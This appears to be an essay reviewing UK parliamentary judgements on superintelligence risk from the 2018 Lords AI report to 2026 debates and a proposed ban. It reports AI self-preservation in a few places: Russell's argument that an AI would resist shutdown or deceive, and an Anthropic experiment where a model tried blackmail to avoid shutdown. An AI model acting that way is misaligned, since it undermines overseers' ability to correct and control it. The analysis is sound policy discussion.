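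*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human survival without being general, human-level or superintelligent. If that is right, the committee could not rule out existential risk just by limiting itself to narrow AI. The paper also argues that, because the timeline is unknown, some research into the risks should begin immediately.

### The distraction claim

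The distraction claim is about cause and effect, and the committee reported no evidence for it. The claim also fits a little awkwardly with the next paragraph, where the committee explained that witnesses who complained about negative coverage wanted the public to hear more about AI's benefits, and feared the sort of hostility that genetically modified crops had met. Someone worried about AI's reputation might want the public to hear less about biased algorithms as well as less about superintelligence.

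The committee's own sources count a little against the claim, as does the attention to inequality in Beard's submission. In its chapter on risk, the committee relied on the Future of Humanity Institute for the warning that AI could automate "spear phishing", the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. It also cited a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, published by that institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and others.

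Two political scientists at the University of Zurich published a direct test seven years later, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

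Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

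Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

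In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third study found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so it was not a full repeat of the second.

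This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about Parliament. The participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas ministers have limited time and research councils have limited money. Reading five headlines also differs from following years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

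The committee made a more specific claim about distraction in research. It warned that the focus on deep learning risked drawing attention away from other branches of AI that might produce the next big advances. Research grants and doctoral places are limited, so one branch could lose out to another. Anyone who claims that superintelligence distracts from nearer harms needs to identify a similarly limited budget and show that the money or time would otherwise have gone to those harms. The subject evidently took little of the committee's own time, since the members gave it a sentence and spent a whole chapter on other risks.

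### What the committee did about risk

That chapter is considerably better than the dismissal. On the problems of the next few years the members were often specific.

The committee could foresee AI systems causing harm through mistakes, particularly when an algorithm "learns and evolves of its own accord". Lawyers disagreed about whether existing liability law was adequate. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought courts would always reach a decision on liability, while Karen Yeung of King's College London pointed out that somebody would already have been harmed by the time they did. The committee asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, to investigate.

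Researchers in Cambridge had suggested that scientists not publish the roughly 1% of applied AI research that carried a high risk of misuse. The committee did not go that far, but it recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI projects unless applicants showed how their work could be misused and what they would do to prevent it. It also discussed "adversarial" attacks, in which someone alters a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but an AI system misidentifies the object in it.

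Two of the report's proposals have some bearing on more powerful machines. One was an ethical code for AI, for which the committee suggested five principles, the fifth being that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This covers an army that builds a killer robot. But it restricts only the power people give to AI, so it does not cover Bostrom's case, in which people give a machine a harmless-looking goal and it acquires the power to hurt them while pursuing it.

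The committee also proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would develop a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. It had heard in Cambridge that countries might enter an arms race and disregard safety, and it wanted Britain to steer them towards cooperation. An arms race would also make superintelligence more dangerous, so the summit was probably the most useful part of the report for someone who shared Bostrom's fears, although the committee did not propose it for that reason.

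### Reactions in 2018

The first objection came the next day from the Entrepreneurs Network, which quoted the verdict in the Summary and argued that the Lords, in concentrating on everyday risks, could have overlooked an existential one. It named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who took the danger seriously, but citing famous people is a weak argument. The think tank also claimed that 14% of experts thought AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile", a figure that came from its own processing of survey data. Its better point was that most experts expected advanced AI to be good for humanity but did not rule out catastrophe, so one can take the risk seriously without being a pessimist.

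The think tank also advised the committee to talk to Lord Rees, an astrophysicist and member of the Lords who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It quoted his view that nobody can yet tell which possibilities are realistic and which belong only in fiction. This position is more modest than Musk's and harder to dismiss, because it requires no forecast.

The writer at UK Human Rights Blog took the proposed code to be a way to "mitigate the risks of AI outstripping human intelligence", though the committee had said nothing of the kind. Later in the same post, the writer complained that the report dealt only with a "more limited, human level AI", but the committee had confined itself mainly to narrow AI. The writer, a lawyer, had quoted the report's definition of general AI and still seemed unsure which kind of AI the report was about.

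The post's main criticism is still a good one. The writer borrowed an everyday version of Bostrom's point about self-preservation from Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who argued that even a machine built only to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off. Similarly, a machine built to maximise human happiness might deceive people if that helped, even if nobody had given it a desire to deceive. The writer concluded that an ethical code could not be relied on to restrain such a system. The code is still useful, because it is addressed to the people who build and use AI, and they can decide not to build something they do not know how to control.

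In July, Bostrom made the case for concern about superintelligence to a parliamentary group on future generations, and Joanna Bryson responded with her argument about the limits of computation. The Lords committee had finished its work by then, but it could have had a similar exchange at its first hearing.

The House of Lords debated the report on 19 November. According to Hansard (2018), the official record, Lord Clement-Jones said that the committee had worked amid both "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" and blind optimism. He said its members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but were not blind optimists either. Based on the evidence, they believed that people could avoid the risks of AI or reduce their impact.

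This was a reasonable account of the committee's work on bias, jobs and data, but a weaker defence of its verdict on superintelligence. A position halfway between two extremes is not necessarily right, and Musk was not the only person who was worried, as Cotton-Barratt's much calmer evidence to MPs had shown. The members had also not asked anyone at their first hearing whether the risks of superintelligence were avoidable. Clement-Jones added that it was important to understand the implications of AI "here and now", and quoted the committee's remit. But the remit did not exclude the long term, and the committee had asked about the next 20 years in its call for evidence.

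Clement-Jones described the government's response to the report as "a mixed scorecard". Ministers had accepted the need for an ethical approach and appointed a chair for the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise them on AI. But the Ministry of Defence was keeping its definition of autonomous weapons, which he said no other country shared. He found this "deeply worrying", especially as Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drones.

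Lord Hollick, another member of the committee, said that predictions of job losses ranged from 10% to nearly 40% of the workforce, and that there was not yet a substantial body of evidence. He still wanted the government to act on skills, investment and the ownership of AI companies. The members were used to making policy under this much uncertainty when the subject was employment.

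## How the judgement has been revisited since 2020

In October 2020 the House of Lords tried out a new procedure for checking what had happened to a select committee's recommendations, starting with the AI report. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the other select committees, ran the follow-up. Lord Clement-Jones and four other original members joined its first hearing, and Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge returned as witnesses.

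Clement-Jones repeated his opening question from 2017 about the biggest opportunities and risks, but asked about the next five years instead of the next ten. According to the transcript, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Wooldridge replied that his predictions had not changed since 2017. The risks he named were the abuse of personal data and complacency about a technology that was "really brittle". His example of complacency was a system in Durham that helped the police decide whether to keep people in custody overnight.

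Wooldridge also told a cautionary story about forecasting. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said roughly that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists. Wooldridge guessed that no radiologist had lost a job to AI since. Hinton was badly wrong about the timing, which matters because peers who fear superintelligence have quoted him in nearly every debate since 2023.

General AI did not come up at the hearing, although four months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training for each. The Liaison Committee published its report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the report's main conclusions were that the government should co-ordinate its AI policy better and move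 from defining AI ethics to putting them into practice.

The Lords did not debate that report until May 2022. Clement-Jones summarised it under five headings: trust, ethics and regulation, government co-ordination, jobs and skills, and Britain's place in the world (Hansard, 2022). He also discussed autonomous weapons. None of this concerned superintelligence. He mentioned Gato, a new system that could perform 604 tasks, as a sign of how fast the field was moving. A single program with that range was some evidence against the committee's claim of "little to no progress" towards general AI, but he drew no conclusion from this.

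### The turn of 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the discussion. By the time the Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, opened the debate. Hansard (2023) records that he borrowed an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who had justified large spending on climate change by the small chance of a very bad outcome rather than by the most likely outcome. Ravensdale thought the same reasoning applied to superintelligence.

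Lord Fairfax of Cameron went further and devoted his five minutes to extinction. He asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. The comparison is vivid, but it makes the AI estimate seem better founded than it is. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from tests and past flights, whereas an AI researcher's 5% is an opinion about something that has never happened. Still, few passengers would board if the engineers said they didn't know the chance of a crash.

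In the same debate, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said that "scaremongering about the future" must not distract people from today's opportunities and risks. She also announced an inquiry into large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, listed "the Existential challenge" as the last of twelve challenges for policy. That November the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries supported a joint declaration. The 2018 Lords committee had wanted a global summit by the end of 2019. Sunak's government also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test new models before and after their release.

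### The 2024 report on language models

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Stowell and with Wooldridge as its specialist adviser, published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee wrote that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks.

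This is close to the verdict of 2018, but the committee did much more to support it. It described how people might lose control by gradually handing power to systems they no longer understood, or because a system pursued goals at odds with human welfare. It also heard from Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, who saw no strong existential risk from language models, and from Stuart Russell. Russell thought such models were "a piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence, because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. He could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years.

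The members concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The first forecast has held so far. If "highly likely" means 95%, the second leaves a one in twenty chance, within a decade, of something the committee defined as a global threat to human life, and worrying about that hardly seems an exaggeration. As in 2018, the strongest wording was in the summary. In the main text, the members conclude only that they "hope concerns about existential risk will decline" and that the government should still monitor every eventuality.

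The committee was more worried about catastrophes short of extinction, such as a biological attack killing over a thousand people in Britain. It judged these unlikely within three years but found no agreed warning signs for them. It therefore called for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models, which someone who feared superintelligence would also want. It said that relying on companies' voluntary promises would be naive.

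The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, complained that only seven of its 259 paragraphs dealt with the danger of AI "turning the tables on its human masters", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). He inferred that the committee had not taken this risk very seriously, and said he was not happy to rely on hope. His count is right, but his criticism is a little unfair, because the section on catastrophic risk also covers systems that might improve themselves and act on their own.

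One committee member agreed with him. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port told the House that he had expressed "a dissentient view" during the inquiry because some of the science worried him. Stowell defended the report's balance, saying that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities.

The minister, Lord Vallance, replied that experts hotly debated the existential threat. According to Hansard, he quoted Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and contrasted him with Hinton. This did not settle the question, but Vallance also promised that the government would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models and give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

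### The debates of January 2026

Fourteen months later the government had not published a bill, and the Lords held two debates on superintelligence in a month. Fairfax opened the first, on 8 January, by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that future AI systems might evade human control. Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Hansard, 2026). On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for an international moratorium on development.

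Both thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, for its help. Several speakers used the same quotations, including an admission by the head of the AI company Anthropic that people understood perhaps 3% of how current systems work. The number of worried peers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it shows that the campaign was persuasive.

Hunt argued in Hansard (2026) that the companies could not stop by themselves. Each felt it had to go faster because its rivals were, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. An agreement would solve this problem if countries could reach one, and Hunt pointed out that they had agreed to reduce nuclear arms in the 1980s and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s.

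Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave the best reply. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can detect, yet North Korea still built them. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide. If the first to build it won everything, a moratorium that only the West followed could let North Korea or al-Qaeda win.

Hunt was asking for an international moratorium, so part of this argument does not apply to his proposal. The rest depends on how easy it is to build superintelligence in secret. Lord Goldsmith had argued on 8 January that the most advanced AI needs very large data centres and state-of-the-art chips, which manufacturers can make only with a few scarce machines. If he is right, governments could monitor the few places where superintelligence might be built. That would become harder if building it took much less computing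 power, and no speaker estimated how soon that might happen.

Other peers accepted the danger but had doubts about a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was President. Lord Patel worried about losing medical advances. Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked the government to consult on regulating general AI. As part of this, he wanted it to consider the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which can test them only with the companies' agreement.

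Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed a commission like Baroness Warnock's on IVF. Warnock's inquiry recommended a 14-day limit on research using human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days, so the rule was ready long before anyone needed it. Harding, who had been a member of Stowell's committee when it called existential concerns exaggerated, now spoke of "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control.

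In the two debates, the ministers Lord Leong (8 January) and Baroness Lloyd of Effra (29 January) both said that existing regulators should supervise most AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks. They added that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was funding £15 million of research on keeping AI under control. Lloyd would not speculate about legislation. Leong acknowledged that some experts expected general AI by 2030, and on 3 February he told the House that some believed AI could exceed human capabilities by then (Hansard, 2026).

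Regulating how AI is used makes sense for a program that reads x-rays, because the hospital regulator knows what can go wrong. It does little to prevent harm from a system that becomes dangerous while its developer is still building or testing it. Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether the policy gave developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

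### A proposed ban and the Prime Minister's statement

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law, though such bills seldom become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

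Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the letter's signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach. On 28 September the Foreign Office gave Goldsmith, one of the signatories, a written answer about international regulation. It repeated the policy of supervising AI at the point of use and described Britain's work with other countries on testing.

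Burnham's tone was different when he appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. The MP Liam Byrne asked him about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham read out part of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduced. The institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It called the prospect of AI building better AI with no human involvement "highly uncertain".

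This possibility is the last step of Bostrom's argument, and the Lords never asked him about that step in 2017. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported Burnham as saying that it had "come a lot closer in recent months". He called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and wanted a G20 deal in 2027.

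That is very different from treating superintelligence as out of kilter with reality. It is also much less specific than Sobel's bill, since a company could accept the principle and continue as before, believing that it was in control. The institute told Burnham that existing safety methods had "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

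### What the people of the 2018 inquiry have said since

Clement-Jones has moved furthest from the 2018 judgement. In July 2023 he still sounded much as he had five years earlier, telling the House that opinion about AI was swinging even more than during the committee's inquiry and that people needed to separate hype from reality. The main risks he listed were problems such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation (Hansard, 2023). But he also asked the minister whether the government should regulate before general AI arrived.

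By 29 January 2026 he was "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory", especially in defence. He said that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years and that no method existed for controlling it. He had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he described as seeking a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a successful treaty, saying that every country had signed it within two years. Every country had ratified it only by 2009, and agreement was easier because manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals.

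In that speech, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he mentioned the 2018 committee once, to say that it had recommended an approach like Warnock's and that nobody had followed it. He did not mention its verdict on superintelligence there or in his speeches of May 2022, July 2023 and 8 January 2026. These speeches are not a retraction, since he could consistently believe that the fears were unrealistic in 2018 and are realistic now.

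Other members have moved less. Lord Giddens said in July 2023 that he did "not wholly agree" with Hinton that AI was an existential threat. His reason, recorded in Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. He also said that universities were struggling with "much more mundane problems", such as whether students had written their own essays. The Bishop of Oxford, who was more anxious, quoted Pope John Paul II on humanity's fear that its own technology could become a means of self-destruction, and asked the government to commit to the precautionary principle.

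Lord St John of Bletso recalled in the same debate that the committee had made "a deep dive" into the benefits and risks of AI. The conclusion he mentioned was the need for joined-up regulation, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023). Lord Holmes of Richmond called AI "just the latest tools in our human hands" in 2022. In June 2026 he demanded a general AI law immediately, for reasons he described as economic, social, democratic and psychological (Hansard, 2026).

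Wooldridge advised the 2024 inquiry, but advisers do not vote on a committee's report, so his role is not evidence of what he thought of its conclusions. Bostrom has been less involved with Parliament, though Fairfax quoted him in 2023 on the need for AI developers and safety researchers to be on the same side. Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, a month after he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about how people might live if superintelligence turned out well.

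### The claims of 2017 and 2018 beside present AI

Two descriptions of AI from the committee's inquiry are now out of date. Bostrom told the Lords in October 2017 that AI had very little ability to reason or to understand language, and six months later the committee wrote that there had been little to no progress towards general AI.

In February 2024 Stowell's committee listed translation, summarising, conversation and computer programming among the uses of a single type of model. That November she told the House that such models had made huge advances in mathematics and reasoning within a few months. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Baroness Foster told the Lords that Anthropic's own model had carried out 80% to 90% of the work autonomously. By November 2026 AI was helping to build newer AI systems.

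The committee's statement was fair about the products of 2018, but these events show how little it revealed about the future. A system that can write, program and carry out most of a hacking operation arrived within eight years, and it is much more general than anything the members saw. These events don't refute Bostrom, because he had made no prediction about the following decade.

People still disagree about how general current AI is. In January 2026 Tarassenko used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from matching an unskilled person to outperforming everyone. He put general AI at the lowest level but expected the next generation of models to reach the second. He said AI had reached the highest level only in narrow fields, as AlphaFold had in predicting the shapes of proteins.

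None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. In the espionage campaign, people misused AI, which the 2018 committee had warned about. Bostrom's argument also requires machines with harmful goals that resist correction. Peers cited an experiment as evidence of this, in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The experiment supports Bostrom's prediction that a system will sometimes protect itself to pursue its goals. But Anthropic had invented the situation to see what the model would do, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

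A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still doubt that superintelligence is near. According to Tarassenko's summary, LeCun thinks that language is a small part of intelligence, that the real world is complex and messy, and that language models will not lead to superintelligence. Baroness Bennett told the Lords that a growing number of experts thought a machine would need a body. Giddens's point about institutions strengthens the case, because a machine that out-thought every biologist would still need laboratories, money and people willing to run its experiments. Its effects might come slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is an example, because AI got better at reading scans but hospitals still needed radiologists.

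This argument is serious but probably weakest when applied to AI research itself. Most experiments run on computers that the companies already own, and the companies are keen to let AI run them. If AI can greatly speed up its own development, it may also find whatever language models lack. The institute said in its letter to Burnham that this was already happening to some extent, and that nobody knew how far it would go.
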